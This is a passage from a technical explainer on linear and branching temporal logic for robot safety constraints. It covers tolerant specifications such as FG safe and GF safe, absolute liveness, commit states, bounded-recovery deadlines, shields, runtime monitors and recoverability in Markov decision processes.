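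The implication compares only the degrees of failure, not the number of failures, and it doesn't require the lamp to have caused the falls. If the lamp flickered once on the first day and the robot fell a thousand times years later, the implication would still be satisfied, provided that the robot eventually stopped falling.

The same semantics can weaken a requirement that requests be answered, such as "every call for help is eventually answered", G(call → F answer). At the value 0111, the trace violates this requirement but still satisfies GF call → GF answer, which means that if calls keep coming forever, so do answers, although some individual calls may go unanswered. Computer scientists already knew this weaker condition as strong fairness. At 0011, the trace satisfies another established condition, weak fairness, which requires infinitely many answers if there is a call at every step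 from some point on. Tabuada and Neider see the fact that both conditions emerge without being explicitly built in as a sign that their semantics is natural.

### What tolerance costs

Once a robot has been safe at least once and has failed at least once, "always safe" can no longer have the value 1111 or 0000. The other three values remain possible, however long the robot is observed. FG safe and GF safe therefore have no good or bad prefixes. Even if the robot is at the bottom of a pit after ten years, an inspector can't conclude that it has violated either constraint without knowing that there is no way out.

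FG safe allows any finite number of failures. For any fixed k, "at most k failures" is a safety property, because failure k + 1 completes a bad prefix. A trace satisfies FG safe if it has at most k failures for some k, which need not be fixed in advance. The robot may spend its first million steps in the pit and still satisfy the constraint.

GF safe has a similar gap in time. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2018), in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, point out that a system can answer every request even though the waiting times grow without limit. The robot can exploit this if the pit has a reliable ramp. On its first round it spends one step at home and one in the passage, then drops into the pit, stays for one step and climbs out. On its second round it stays in the pit for two steps, on its third for three, and so on:

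S S U S S U U S S U U U S S U U U U …

Every round contains safe steps and the rounds never end, so the trace satisfies GF safe. After k complete rounds the robot has taken 2k safe steps and 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 unsafe ones. The share of safe steps is

2k / (2k + k(k + 1)/2) = 4/(k + 5).

The share is two thirds after one round, 4% after 95 rounds (4,750 steps) and 1% after 395 rounds (79,000 steps). It rises briefly at the start of each round, but its peak in round k + 1 is only 4/(k + 4), so it tends to zero. The robot satisfies GF safe with probability 1 even though it is almost always in the pit.

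To do this, the robot has to count its rounds without limit, which a robot with a fixed policy and finite memory can't do in a building with finitely many states. With probability 1, such a robot eventually settles into a set of situations that it keeps revisiting, each of which takes up a fixed positive share of its time in the long run. If it satisfies GF safe, at least one of these situations is safe, so it spends a positive share of its time safe, though that share can be tiny. The argument doesn't apply to a learning agent that keeps changing its policy.

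A robot that is almost always safe can also get the value 0011. Suppose that on round k the robot waits at home for k steps, then walks through the passage and spends one step in the pit. The share of safe steps tends to 1, but the robot never stops falling into the pit, so it violates FG safe. Robust LTL gives it the same value as the robot that is almost always in the pit, and a lower value than the one that spent its first million steps there and then never failed again. Limiting the length of each stay in the pit would separate the two robots with the value 0011, but a constraint with such a deadline would have bad prefixes again.

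## Testing whether a formula can absorb any past

Under FG safe, there must be a point after which the robot never falls, whether it has already fallen a thousand times or not at all. The requirement under GF safe is also the same whatever the robot's past. Other constraints leave the robot fewer ways to satisfy them after a bad start, even when no start makes satisfying them impossible. *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* (Sistla, 1994) defines this difference and gives a test for it that is often short enough to do by hand.

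### Adding and deleting a past

Let w be a trace and u a finite sequence of label sets, so that uw is w with the past u in front of it. Sistla defines three classes of property:

- Absolute liveness: some trace satisfies the property, and whenever w satisfies it, so does uw for every u.
- Stable: whenever w satisfies the property, so does every suffix of w, meaning what is left after deleting a finite beginning.
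- Fairness: the property is both absolutely live and stable.

The word "fairness" comes from concurrent programs. For example, GF run means that a process gets a turn infinitely often.

A satisfiable formula φ is absolutely live exactly when φ ≡ Fφ, where ≡ means that the same traces satisfy both sides. Any trace that satisfies φ also satisfies Fφ, because "eventually" includes the present. For the other direction, suppose φ is absolutely live and w satisfies Fφ. Then some suffix of w satisfies φ, and adding the earlier part of w back in front preserves this, so w satisfies φ. Conversely, suppose φ ≡ Fφ and w satisfies φ. For any finite u, the trace uw satisfies Fφ, and therefore φ. The formula has to be satisfiable because no trace satisfies "false" or "eventually false", which makes the two equivalent.

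By a similar argument, φ is stable exactly when φ ≡ Gφ.

| φ | Fφ is equivalent to | Absolutely live? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G safe | FG safe | no | yes |
| F goal | F goal | yes | no |
| FG safe | FG safe | yes | yes |
| GF safe | GF safe | yes | yes |
| safe ∨ F goal | F safe ∨ F goal | no | no |
| FG safe ∧ GF home | FG safe ∧ GF home | yes | yes |

The last row is an example of a general rule from Kazemi and colleagues, who show that joining absolutely live formulas with "and" or "or" gives another absolutely live formula, as long as the result is satisfiable. If a designer writes a list of absolutely live constraints, a failure can't make them jointly impossible, though it can with ordinary liveness properties, because a trace that satisfies the whole list still does so with any past in front of it. Two constraints can still contradict each other, as FG home and FG ¬home do,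 but the conflict exists from the start, so the designer can find it before the robot moves.

The only absolutely live safety property is the trivial one that every trace satisfies. But putting F in front of any satisfiable formula φ gives an absolutely live formula, since FFφ ≡ Fφ. Fφ is also the strictest absolutely live constraint that follows from φ, because if φ implies an absolutely live ψ, then Fφ implies Fψ, which is equivalent to ψ. FG safe is therefore the smallest weakening of G safe that can absorb any past.

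Putting F in front of other formulas can weaken them much more. F(safe U goal) no longer requires the robot to stay safe. It is equivalent to F goal, because safe U goal is true at the moment the robot reaches the goal, whatever it did on the way.

### When a bad start removes an option

The formula safe ∨ F goal has no bad prefix, since any finite trace can be extended to one that reaches the goal. But safe, on the left side, applies only to the first step. A robot that starts in the home room satisfies the formula immediately and can then do anything, while one that starts in the pit can satisfy it only by reaching the goal. If a locked door blocks the way to the goal, climbing the ramp back to the home room doesn't satisfy the formula.

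Alpern and Schneider compare three strengths of liveness, which differ in how much the right continuation may depend on the past. Under ordinary liveness, every beginning can be continued so that the whole trace satisfies the property, but different beginnings may need different continuations. Under uniform liveness, a single continuation works after every beginning. Under absolute liveness, every trace that satisfies the property works as a continuation after every beginning.

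The formula safe ∨ F goal is uniformly live, because any continuation that reaches the goal satisfies it, whatever the past. A property can also be live but not uniformly live. Suppose the robot must eventually stay home forever if the passage was lit at the first step, and eventually stay away forever if it was dark. No single continuation satisfies the property in both cases, so the robot has to remember the first step forever.

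Alpern and Schneider considered absolute liveness too narrow to define liveness, because it excludes requirements such as "every call is eventually answered", G(call → F answer). A trace with no calls and no answers satisfies this requirement, but adding a single call at the start makes the trace violate it. Sistla gives the same counterexample for requests to use a resource, although he later lists the formula in the same paper as one that passes the test. The counterexample is right, since the trace with one unanswered call satisfies Fφ but not φ.

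The constraint that every fall is eventually followed by a return home, G(¬safe → F home), fails the test for the same reason. A robot locked out of the home room can satisfy it by never falling, but after one fall it needs to get home and can't. GF home is stricter but absolutely live, so weakening a constraint can make it worse at absorbing failures.

Robust LTL weakens "every call is eventually answered" to GF call → GF answer, which is a fairness property. Sistla's example of a fairness property has the same form, with messages sent and received on a channel instead of calls and answers.

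### The term "prefix-independent"

Kazemi and his co-authors describe absolutely live specifications as "prefix-independent", meaning that adding a finite prefix doesn't affect satisfaction. The usual definition is stricter. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (Newman and Plummer, 2026) calls a property prefix-independent if a trace w satisfies it exactly when uw does, for any finite prefix u, so removing a prefix doesn't affect satisfaction either. F goal fails this condition because if the robot visits the goal only once, at the first step, deleting that step turns a satisfying trace into a violating one. The satisfiable properties that meet the stricter definition are exactly the fairness properties.

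*Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs* (2022) uses the more precise term "prefix-increasing" for objectives that stay satisfied when a prefix is added. Under F goal, past failures can't stop the robot from satisfying the formula, and a robot that has already reached the goal has satisfied it. Under GF safe, neither past failures nor past successes affect whether the formula is satisfied.

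Many fairness properties can be recognised quickly from their syntax. In *Compositional Approach to Suspension and Other Improvements to LTL Translation*, Babiak, Badie and colleagues call a formula "suspendable" if every branch of its syntax tree contains at least one F and at least one G. Such a formula is true either at every position of a trace or at none. FG safe ∧ GF home is suspendable. The check can miss formulas written in an unusual way. For example, G(safe ∨ F safe) is equivalent to GF safe, but the check misses it because its first "safe" has only a G above it.

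### Running the test on a computer

The equivalence test doesn't depend on how the formula is written, and existing tools can run it. Spot's *ltlfilt*, a command-line filter for LTL formulas, has an option for checking equivalence. The command

`ltlfilt -f 'F(a | F b)' --equivalent-to 'a | F b'`

would print the first formula if the two were equivalent. They aren't, so it prints nothing.

Absolute liveness is easier to check than ordinary liveness, although it is the stronger condition. The equivalence φ ≡ Fφ fails exactly when some trace satisfies Fφ ∧ ¬φ, and an algorithm can decide whether such a trace exists using memory polynomial in the length of the formula. To check ordinary liveness, an algorithm must determine whether each of infinitely many finite beginnings can be extended to a trace that satisfies φ. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*,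 prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it needs exponential memory in the worst case. Some earlier papers had wrongly stated that polynomial memory was enough.

The test also has a version for formulas about a whole random process instead of a single trace. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) proves that a satisfiable formula Φ of the probabilistic logic PCTL is absolutely live exactly when it is equivalent to "with positive probability, eventually Φ".

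### A test on the automaton

An agent that tracks its constraint with an automaton needs to know which memory states represent a loss of options. Let L(q) be the set of traces that the automaton accepts when it starts in memory state q, and let q₀ be its initial state. Kazemi and his co-authors prove a lemma about deterministic Büchi automata. The lemma needs an automaton that accepts at least one trace and has a transition for every label set in every state. Such an automaton accepts an absolutely live property exactly when

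L(q₀) ⊆ L(q) for every reachable state q.

To prove this, suppose first that the property is absolutely live. Let u be a sequence that takes the automaton from q₀ to q, and let w be a trace in L(q₀). Then uw is also in L(q₀). The automaton is deterministic, so its only run on uw is in state q after reading u. That run is accepting, and acceptance depends only on the states a run visits infinitely often, so the part that starts in q is accepting too. Hence w is in L(q).

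Conversely, suppose the containment holds, and take any w in L(q₀) and any u. Reading u takes the automaton to some reachable state q. Since w is in L(q), the automaton accepts uw, so the property is absolutely live.

The automaton for G safe fails the test because it accepts no trace from its violated state. The automaton for safe ∨ F goal also fails. It needs a state for a robot that started unsafe and still has to reach the goal. A trace that is safe only at its first step and never reaches the goal is in L(q₀), but the automaton rejects it from that state.

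For a stable property the containment is reversed, L(q) ⊆ L(q₀). Both containments hold for a fairness property, so all reachable states in a deterministic automaton for it accept the same traces. For example, the "up" and "down" states for GF safe record whether the latest step was safe, but the robot can still achieve the same things from either. Such states can still be necessary. Diekert and his co-authors show this with "infinitely many a's", which needs a two-state automaton even though the same continuations satisfy it after any beginning.

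The lemma fails for nondeterministic automata. The previous section's nondeterministic automaton for FG safe accepts FG safe from its "waiting" state, but from its "committed" state, where a failure ends the run, it accepts only the smaller set G safe. The containment therefore fails, although FG safe is absolutely live. The proof breaks down because the automaton may accept uw by a different run, one that is still waiting after u. A bad nondeterministic choice therefore looks as if the robot had lost an option. The deterministic co-Büchi automaton for FG safe avoids this problem. The proof carries over to it because acceptance again depends only on the run's long-term behavior, and both of its states accept exactly FG safe.

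### Commit states

When a robot's task isn't absolutely live, it helps to know which steps rule out some ways of completing it. Taheri and Aksaray (2026), in *Temporal-Logic-Aware Frontier-Based Exploration*, study co-safe tasks, which a robot can finish in finite time. Their automata read finite sequences and have accepting states, where the task is complete, and a "trash" state, where it has become impossible. A commit state is any other state from which the automaton rejects some sequence that it would accept from the initial state. The containment in the lemma fails at such a state, although the robot can still finish the task. A satisfiable co-safe task is absolutely live exactly when its automaton has no reachable commit or trash state.

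Their example formula is

(¬b U a) ∨ ((¬a U b) ∧ F c).

Suppose a robot has a parcel that it can deliver to desk a or desk b. If it reaches b first, it also needs a stamp from office c, which it can collect before or after the delivery. The automaton has four states:

| Memory state | What still completes the task |
|---|---|
| Start | reaching a before b, or reaching b first and visiting c at some time |
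| Needs c (b came first) | visiting c |
| Has c (c came first) | reaching a or b |
| Done | nothing more is necessary |

"Needs c" is a commit state because reaching a satisfies the formula from the start but not after b. "Has c" isn't one, because seeing c early doesn't rule out any way of satisfying the formula.

To find commit states without trying every possible sequence, Taheri and Aksaray run two copies of the automaton on the same input, one from the initial state and the other from the state being tested. The tested state is a commit state if some input leaves only the first copy accepting, because that input would have completed the task from the start but not from the tested state. From (start, needs c), reading a leads to (done, needs c), so "needs c" is a commit state. From (start, has c), the only other reachable pairs are (has c, has c), (needs c, done) and (done, done). The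 first copy is never the only one in "done", so "has c" is not a commit state. An automaton with n states has at most n² pairs, so the search is finite.

### Exploring without giving up an option

Taheri and Aksaray use the result to guide a robot across a grid whose labels it doesn't know in advance. Its sensors reveal the labels of nearby cells. As soon as the known cells contain a route that completes the task, the robot takes it. Otherwise it heads for a frontier, a known cell next to an unknown one. It plans these trips in the product of the grid and the automaton, since two routes to the same cell can leave it in different memory states. The score of a route to frontier x is

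(α₁ · I(x) + α₂ · Ω) / Wᵅ³,

where I(x) is the number of cells that the robot would reveal there, W is the cost of the route, and the α's are positive weights. Ω measures progress towards completing the task. It is −∞ if the route ends in the trash state and −α₁|X|/α₂ if it ends in a commit state, where |X| is the number of cells in the grid. In the second case the numerator becomes α₁(I(x) − |X|), which is negative because no frontier reveals the whole grid. The robot therefore enters a commit state only when it has no better frontier left.

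In Taheri and Aksaray's main test, the robot must find a person and take them to a safe exit. Some regions lie at the bottom of slippery slopes that the robot can't climb back up. On 500 random maps of 20 × 20 cells, each with five such regions, their method completed the task every time. A 2013 method by Ayala, Andersson and Belta completed it on 35% of the maps and got stuck on the rest. Without the slippery regions, both methods always succeeded, and the new one needed 46 steps on average instead of 56. They attribute this smaller gain to the term for newly revealed cells rather than the commit states.

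The perfect score is partly due to the choice of maps. On each map, the robot could reach a person and an exit without going down a slope. The proof that the method always finds a solution if one exists relies on a similar assumption, that when only commit states are left to explore, entering one will not make the task impossible. The proof therefore does not cover cases where the robot must risk making the task impossible in order to keep exploring.

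The method also requires the designer to know about the slopes. The sensors detect a lower region before the robot enters it, and the formula forbids leaving such a region before reaching an exit. The robot computes the commit states from this formula before it moves, so an unmarked slope would produce no commit state even though it would also trap the robot.

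## Deadlines for recovery

A robot that enters a commit state permanently loses some ways of completing its task. Under a deadline for recovery, a failure only uses up some of the time the robot has to recover, and a single safe step resets the deadline. The deadline also limits how long the robot can stay in the pit, which GF safe does not.

### Bounded recovery

Bounded recovery requires the robot to be safe again within k steps of every failure:

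G(¬safe → F≤k safe).

F≤k safe is short for safe ∨ X safe ∨ XX safe ∨ …, with up to k next operators, so G F≤k safe is ordinary LTL. A trace satisfies G F≤k safe exactly when it never contains k + 1 failures in a row. With k = 0, the formula is equivalent to G safe. It gets weaker as k grows, but it is stricter than GF safe for every k.

For k = 3, a deterministic automaton counts the failures since the last safe step:

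| Memory state | After a safe step | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | violated |
| Violated | violated | violated |

On the trace S U U U S U S, the automaton moves through states 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 0, and the robot can still satisfy the constraint. A fourth failure in a row would move the automaton to the violated state permanently, even if the robot climbed out one step later. Bounded recovery is a safety property because every violating trace contains four failures in a row, and the prefix ending with them is a bad prefix. The constraint allows any number of separate failures, as long as the robot recovers from each by the deadline. In general, the automaton needs k + 2 memory states.

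Bounded recovery is not absolutely live, because adding four failures to the start of a safe trace makes it a violating one. The robot loses options before it misses the deadline. From state 0 it can fail three times in a row without missing the deadline, but from state 2 it can fail only once more. It can regain these options by returning to state 0, whereas it couldn't regain the options it lost by entering a commit state.

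Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that "something good will happen eventually" is a classic liveness property, while "something good will happen within a certain time" behaves much like a safety property. He argued that they differ because time keeps passing. In LTL every trace is infinite, so a deadline k steps after a failure arrives whatever the robot does.

### Recovering and staying recovered

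A deadline alone is a weak requirement. With k = 3, the robot can alternate forever between three steps in the pit and one step outside it, satisfying the constraint while spending three quarters of its time in the pit. Bounded recovery guarantees that at least one of every k + 1 consecutive steps is safe, but with k = 99 that is only 1% of steps.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, add a second requirement. Their example is a self-driving car that occasionally drifts out of its lane. The car should return quickly (recoverability) and then stay in the lane for a good while (durability). They use signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL whose basic statements compare a measured quantity, such as a distance, with a threshold, and whose temporal operators have time limits. For a recovery deadline α and a minimum safe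 period β, their formula is

R(α, β) = ¬safe U≤α G<β safe.

G<β safe means that the robot is safe for β steps, counting the current one. R(α, β) therefore requires an unbroken series of at most α failures, followed by at least β safe steps. The simpler formula F≤α G<β safe would let the robot recover, fall again and recover again, as long as one recovery started within α steps and lasted β steps. The left side of the until in R(α, β) rules this out by requiring the first recovery to last β steps.

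Chen and his co-authors suggest putting G in front to cover every recovery. Taken literally, this is far too strict, because G also applies the formula at safe steps. At the last safe step before a new fall, the robot stays safe for only one step, so the formula fails for any β above 1. Applying it only at failures avoids the problem:

G(¬safe → R(α, β)).

When β = 1, this constraint is bounded recovery with k = α. With a larger β, the robot's worst long-run behavior is to alternate α failures with β safe steps, so at least β/(α + β) of its steps are safe in the long run. For α = 3 and β = 9, that is three quarters, compared with one quarter under the deadline alone. The constraint is still a safety property, so the robot cannot undo a violation, whether it missed the deadline or fell again too soon.

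### Why some recoveries cannot be ranked

Chen and colleagues also measure how well a system recovers. If it takes r steps to recover and then stays safe for d steps, its score is the pair

(α − r, d − β).

The first number is the time to spare before the deadline, and the second is the time beyond the required safe period. Suppose α = 5 and β = 10, and four robots fall into the pit:

| Robot | Steps to recover | Safe steps afterwards | Score |
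|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 15 | (2, 5) |
| B | 2 | 13 | (3, 3) |
| C | 4 | 11 | (1, 1) |
| D | 7 | 13 | (−2, 3) |

A and B both recovered sooner than C and stayed safe for longer. B recovered sooner than A but stayed safe for less time, so neither can be ranked above the other. Preferring one would require deciding how many steps of lasting safety a step of quicker recovery is worth, and the constraint doesn't specify this. Chen and his co-authors therefore keep the pairs of numbers for both A and B.

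Comparing only the numbers would not rank C and D either, because C recovered sooner but D stayed safe for longer. To rank C higher, since it met both requirements and D missed the deadline, the researchers first count each positive number as 1, each negative number as −1 and zero as 0, and add the two results. C gets 2 and D gets 0. They compare the numbers themselves only when these sums are equal. However, a robot that takes exactly 5 steps to recover and stays safe for exactly 10 has a score of (0, 0), so its sum is also 0. It ties with D even though it satisfies the formula and D does not.

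In one of their tests, a simulated drone delivers packages to two rooftops in a 130-second flight. It should stay at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building, but its load makes it spiral as it climbs, and it repeatedly comes too close. With α = β = 4 seconds, the worst recovery took 4.25 seconds, and the drone then kept its distance for 9.8 seconds. This gives a score of (−0.25, 5.8), where the negative value shows that the drone narrowly missed the recovery deadline. The researchers also scored the same flight on how long the drone took to reach a safe distance and stay there. That score was (−73.3, 48.7), because the last breach ended 77.3 seconds into the flight, more than halfway through.

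Quick recovery and lasting safety can also conflict when a controller chooses its actions. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that steers back sharply, returns to its lane soon and then overshoots, while a more cautious car returns later but stays in the lane longer. The paper's controller computes all the best trade-offs, and a separate decision rule chooses among them. The controller needs a known linear model of the car's motion, and a robot in an unmapped building has no comparable model.

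(Other researchers use "resilience" differently. For Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, it is the largest disturbance that a system can tolerate without violating its specification at all.)

### Shields that hand back control

A deadline can also apply to a safety mechanism's interventions. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware controllers that are too complex to verify. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and immediately replaces any output that would make a violation unavoidable for some possible future inputs, so the combined system always satisfies the safety constraint. Recovery here means returning control to the controller. After an error, a k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the controller's outputs for at most k steps in a row, including the step of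 the error.

The researchers' main example is a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Both roads must have a red light for at least one step before the green light switches from one to the other. They planted a bug in the controller that occasionally skipped this step. When that happened, the shield showed red in both directions for one step and then passed on the controller's outputs again, so the shield was 1-stabilizing.

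The shield enforces the limit with a counter that starts at 0, is set to k after an error and then falls by one at each step. The shield may deviate only while the counter is above 0. After an error, it is often unclear which permitted output the controller should have produced, and so which state the controller is now in. The shield therefore tracks all the possible states and registers a second error only if the next output is wrong in all of them.

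If a second error occurs while the counter is above 1, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode. It still enforces the constraint but no longer has to keep its outputs close to the controller's. This design assumes that errors are rare. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that resets the counter to k after a second error, but this shield is harder to construct, and for some constraints none may exist.

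For some constraints, no recovery deadline k can be guaranteed, even after a single error. Suppose a controller must output "left" forever or "right" forever, and its first output is neither. The shield must replace that output with "left" or "right". If it picks "left" and the controller outputs "right" from then on, the shield must override it forever.

Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016) found this problem in drone mission planning, in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*. One of their rules is itself a recovery deadline, requiring the drone to leave a restricted zone within two steps. When an operator orders the drone to wait inside the zone, the shield sends it to a waypoint outside. The planning software continues as if the drone were still inside and next orders it to a waypoint it can't reach directly from its real position, so the shield has to correct that order too. Some series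 of orders prevent the drone from ever catching up with the plan, so no k-stabilizing shield exists.

An admissible shield guarantees the smallest finite limit on how long a deviation lasts, where such a limit exists. Elsewhere it chooses the correction that could end the deviation soonest if the controller's later outputs help. In the drone example, the planner could help by ordering the drone to wait at one waypoint for a few steps, which would let it catch up. Further errors during recovery don't trigger a fail-safe mode. On a map with 15 waypoints, the shields that Humphrey and colleagues built could hand back control within 5 to 7 steps with the planner's help, depending on the rules they enforced. Without that help, the deviation can last forever, though the drone still obeys the safety rules. Shields for learning agents, by contrast, usually need a model of the environment as well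 as the constraint.

### What an observer can detect

A runtime monitor reads a trace step by step and reports "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet known". Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that the monitor never has to retract "satisfied" or "violated". Amjad and colleagues point out that the complete trace always either satisfies the formula or violates it, so "not yet known" isn't a third truth value.

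Suppose the robot falls into a pit without a ramp at step 10. It violates all four constraints below, but a monitor that sees only the labels detects this at different times:

| Constraint | When the monitor reports a violation |
|---|---|
| G safe | step 10 |
| Bounded recovery, k = 3 | step 13 |
| FG safe | never |
| GF safe | never |

The monitor also can never report that the robot has satisfied any of the four constraints, because even a robot that has never fallen could fall later and stay down. Bollig calls a constraint monitorable if every finite beginning has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. G safe and bounded recovery are monitorable, as all safety properties are. FG safe and GF safe are not, so a monitor for them would report "not yet known" forever.

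A missed deadline doesn't prove that the robot is trapped. If the pit has a ramp that takes six steps to climb, the monitor reports a violation of bounded recovery at step 13, but the robot gets out at step 16 and can still satisfy GF safe and FG safe. However, a monitor with a map showing that the pit had no ramp could report a violation of all four constraints at step 10.

A deadline can limit every stay in the pit or only the average stay. A limit on every stay is easy to monitor, because a single stay that is too long violates it. A limit on the average is harder to monitor. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) shows for response times that no finite observation can refute a claim that the long-run average is at most, or at least, some value, because later responses can always outweigh earlier ones.

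### Choosing the deadline

The harm from a long failure sets an upper limit on k. If a robot's electronics survive four seconds under water and it takes 20 steps per second, then k can be at most 80. The environment also sets a lower limit. If the quickest way out of the pit takes six steps, then with k = 5 every fall leads to a violation, so in that building the constraint is as strict as G safe. When the lower limit is above the upper one, no deadline is both safe and achievable, and the robot must never fall.

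With a complete model, an algorithm can sometimes compute k. Bloem and his co-authors compute it for shields by solving a game in which recovery must end infinitely often, much as in GF safe. Some winning strategies would let successive recoveries take 2, 4, 8 and more steps, but these need unlimited memory. The algorithm finds a strategy without memory, whose recoveries have a fixed maximum length that can serve as k. The designer can then try smaller values until no shield exists.

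A deadline that is too long delays the alarm and lets the agent stay in danger longer. It can also increase computation time. When Bloem and his co-authors added deadlines to common liveness patterns, a limit of 256 steps on "eventually p" took 33 seconds to process. For a more complicated pattern, raising the limit from 12 to 16 steps increased the time from 5.4 to 377 seconds.

A deadline that is too short creates a different problem. Once the robot has missed it, the constraint is violated whether the robot climbs out on the next step or stays in the pit forever, so a learner that optimizes only this constraint gains nothing by climbing out. Adding GF safe to the constraint with "and" would change nothing, because bounded recovery already implies GF safe. The designer would have to keep GF safe as a separate fallback that applies after a missed deadline.

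Choosing a deadline is even harder when recovery depends on chance. Suppose each attempt to climb the ramp takes one step and succeeds with probability one half. The robot misses a deadline of k steps after a fall if k attempts in a row fail, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. With k = 3, it misses the deadline after one fall in eight on average, and the probability that it meets the deadline after all of ten falls is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. To keep the probability of missing the deadline even once below 5%, the designer needs k = 5 for a single fall, k = 8 for ten falls, k = 11 for a hundred and k = 15 for a thousand.

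However large k is, a robot that keeps falling forever will eventually miss a deadline with probability 1, because each fall carries the same chance of a missed deadline. In this building, a robot can therefore satisfy bounded recovery with positive probability only if there is some chance that it eventually stops falling, as FG safe requires. A robot that keeps falling forever can still satisfy GF safe with probability 1.

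## Whether the environment allows recovery

GF safe sets no deadline for getting out of the pit, but that doesn't help if the pit has no exit. From the bottom of such a pit, the building can produce only { } { } { } …, which violates GF safe even though the formula is absolutely live.

### Traps and end components

Suppose the building has three states. In the home room, the robot can wait or enter the passage. From the passage, it returns home with probability 0.9 and falls into the pit with probability 0.1. In the pit, it can wait or, if there is a ramp, climb back to the home room.

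To find out what a robot can keep doing forever, we need the concept of an end component. This is a set of states, with one or more permitted actions for each, that meets two conditions:

- No permitted action can lead out of the set.
- Using only permitted actions, the robot can get from any state in the set to any other.

A robot in a trap has to stay there, while a robot in an end component can choose to stay. The home room with the action "wait" is an end component but not a trap. The building has up to three kinds of end component:

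| End component | With a ramp | Without a ramp | GF safe | FG safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at home | exists | exists | satisfied | satisfied |
| Waiting in the pit | exists | exists | violated | violated |
| Going round through home, passage and pit | exists | does not exist | satisfied | violated |

The home room and the passage don't form an end component by themselves, because walking through the passage can always end in the pit.

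In a finite MDP, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1, whatever the policy. This is because a robot that keeps taking an action will also keep reaching every state the action can lead to. GF safe and FG safe depend only on long-run behavior, so the end component determines whether they hold. GF safe requires at least one state in it to be safe, and FG safe requires all of them to be safe.

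For other LTL formulas, the same analysis works in the product MDP. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, where the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1. Zhang and Guo (2023) use this fact to plan for robots with LTL tasks in *Online Planning of Uncertain MDPs under Temporal Tasks and Safe-Return Constraints*.

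Recoverability therefore comes in degrees. After a fall, the highest probability of satisfying GF safe is 1 if the ramp is reliable, 0.5 if the ramp collapses after a single attempt that succeeds half the time, and 0 if there is no ramp.

### Communicating environments

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy can take the agent from one to the other. Many exploration methods rely on this assumption, which they call ergodicity. In a finite communicating MDP, the agent can reach any chosen state with probability 1, because it always has a route with some chance of success and can keep trying. If the MDP has a safe state, the agent can therefore satisfy GF safe from anywhere by returning to that state again and again.

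A communicating environment is not enough for FG safe. Suppose the pit has a ramp, but the robot has to patrol and can't wait at home. The building is still communicating, and the robot can always get out of the pit. But each round has a 10% chance of a fall, so the robot falls infinitely often with probability 1. FG safe also requires an end component made up entirely of safe states, where the robot could stay out of the pit forever, and this building has none.

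A weakly communicating MDP may have additional states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The remaining states form a trap, within which the agent can get from any state to any other. For example, if the robot arrives through a delivery chute that empties into the home room, it can never go back up the chute, but leaving wasn't a mistake because it couldn't have stayed there. The building with a pit and no ramp is not even weakly communicating, because the robot could wait at home forever or end up in the pit forever, depending on its own choices.

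### Four combinations

In the table below, "reversible" means that the environment offers a way back to safety after the failure in question.

| Formula | Environment | Example | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant (GF safe) | Reversible | A robot falls into a pit with a ramp | It can still satisfy the formula |
| Tolerant (GF safe) | Irreversible | A robot helicopter crashes and can't take off again | Violation is certain, although the labels never prove it |
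| Intolerant (G safe) | Reversible | A delivery robot pushes someone off a bridge, then rescues them | The formula is violated, but the robot can carry on working |
| Intolerant (G safe) | Irreversible | A robot falls into a pit without a ramp | The formula is violated and the robot is stuck |

The second row is the most misleading for a learner, because the formula seems to permit the very failure that makes it unsatisfiable.

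An irreversible step doesn't have to be a failure. If the robot goes through a one-way door into a safe workshop, it can still satisfy FG safe, though it can no longer satisfy GF home.

### Why LTL cannot require a way back

A designer might want to require that a return to safety is always possible, whether or not the robot uses it. LTL can't express this. Computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic, can, because its formulas also refer to runs that the system could have taken. In CTL, A means "on all runs from here" and E means "on some run from here". The requirement is

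AG EF safe,

which means that from every state the system can reach, some run leads to a safe state.

To prove that no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF safe, consider a system that starts in the pit. At each step it can stay there or move to the home room, where it remains. This system satisfies AG EF safe. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do, so every run of this system would satisfy φ, including the one that stays in the pit forever.

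Deleting the move to the home room leaves only the run that stays in the pit. That run satisfies φ, so the new system does too. But the new system doesn't satisfy AG EF safe, because there is no longer any way out of the pit. This is a contradiction, so φ can't exist.

The proof works because deleting runs cannot make a true LTL formula false, but it can remove the possibility of recovery. GF safe cannot express that possibility because it requires the system to actually return to safety. The original system violates GF safe because one run stays in the pit forever, even though the way out is open at every step.

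A single policy's satisfaction probabilities don't settle whether the environment allows recovery. If the robot always waits at home, it produces the same trace whether or not the pit has a ramp, so every LTL formula has the same satisfaction probability in both buildings. The difference appears only when we ask what the best policy could achieve from the pit. The answer depends on the model of the building, which a robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have.

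A designer who builds the system can get around the limit. Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov (2017), in *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis*, study the automatic construction of systems from specifications, and give "there is always a way to reset" as an important property that LTL can't express. Their solution is to add outputs that point out the way. In the building, this would mean a signpost in every room, each pointing along an available route. The LTL formula

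G(G follow → F safe)

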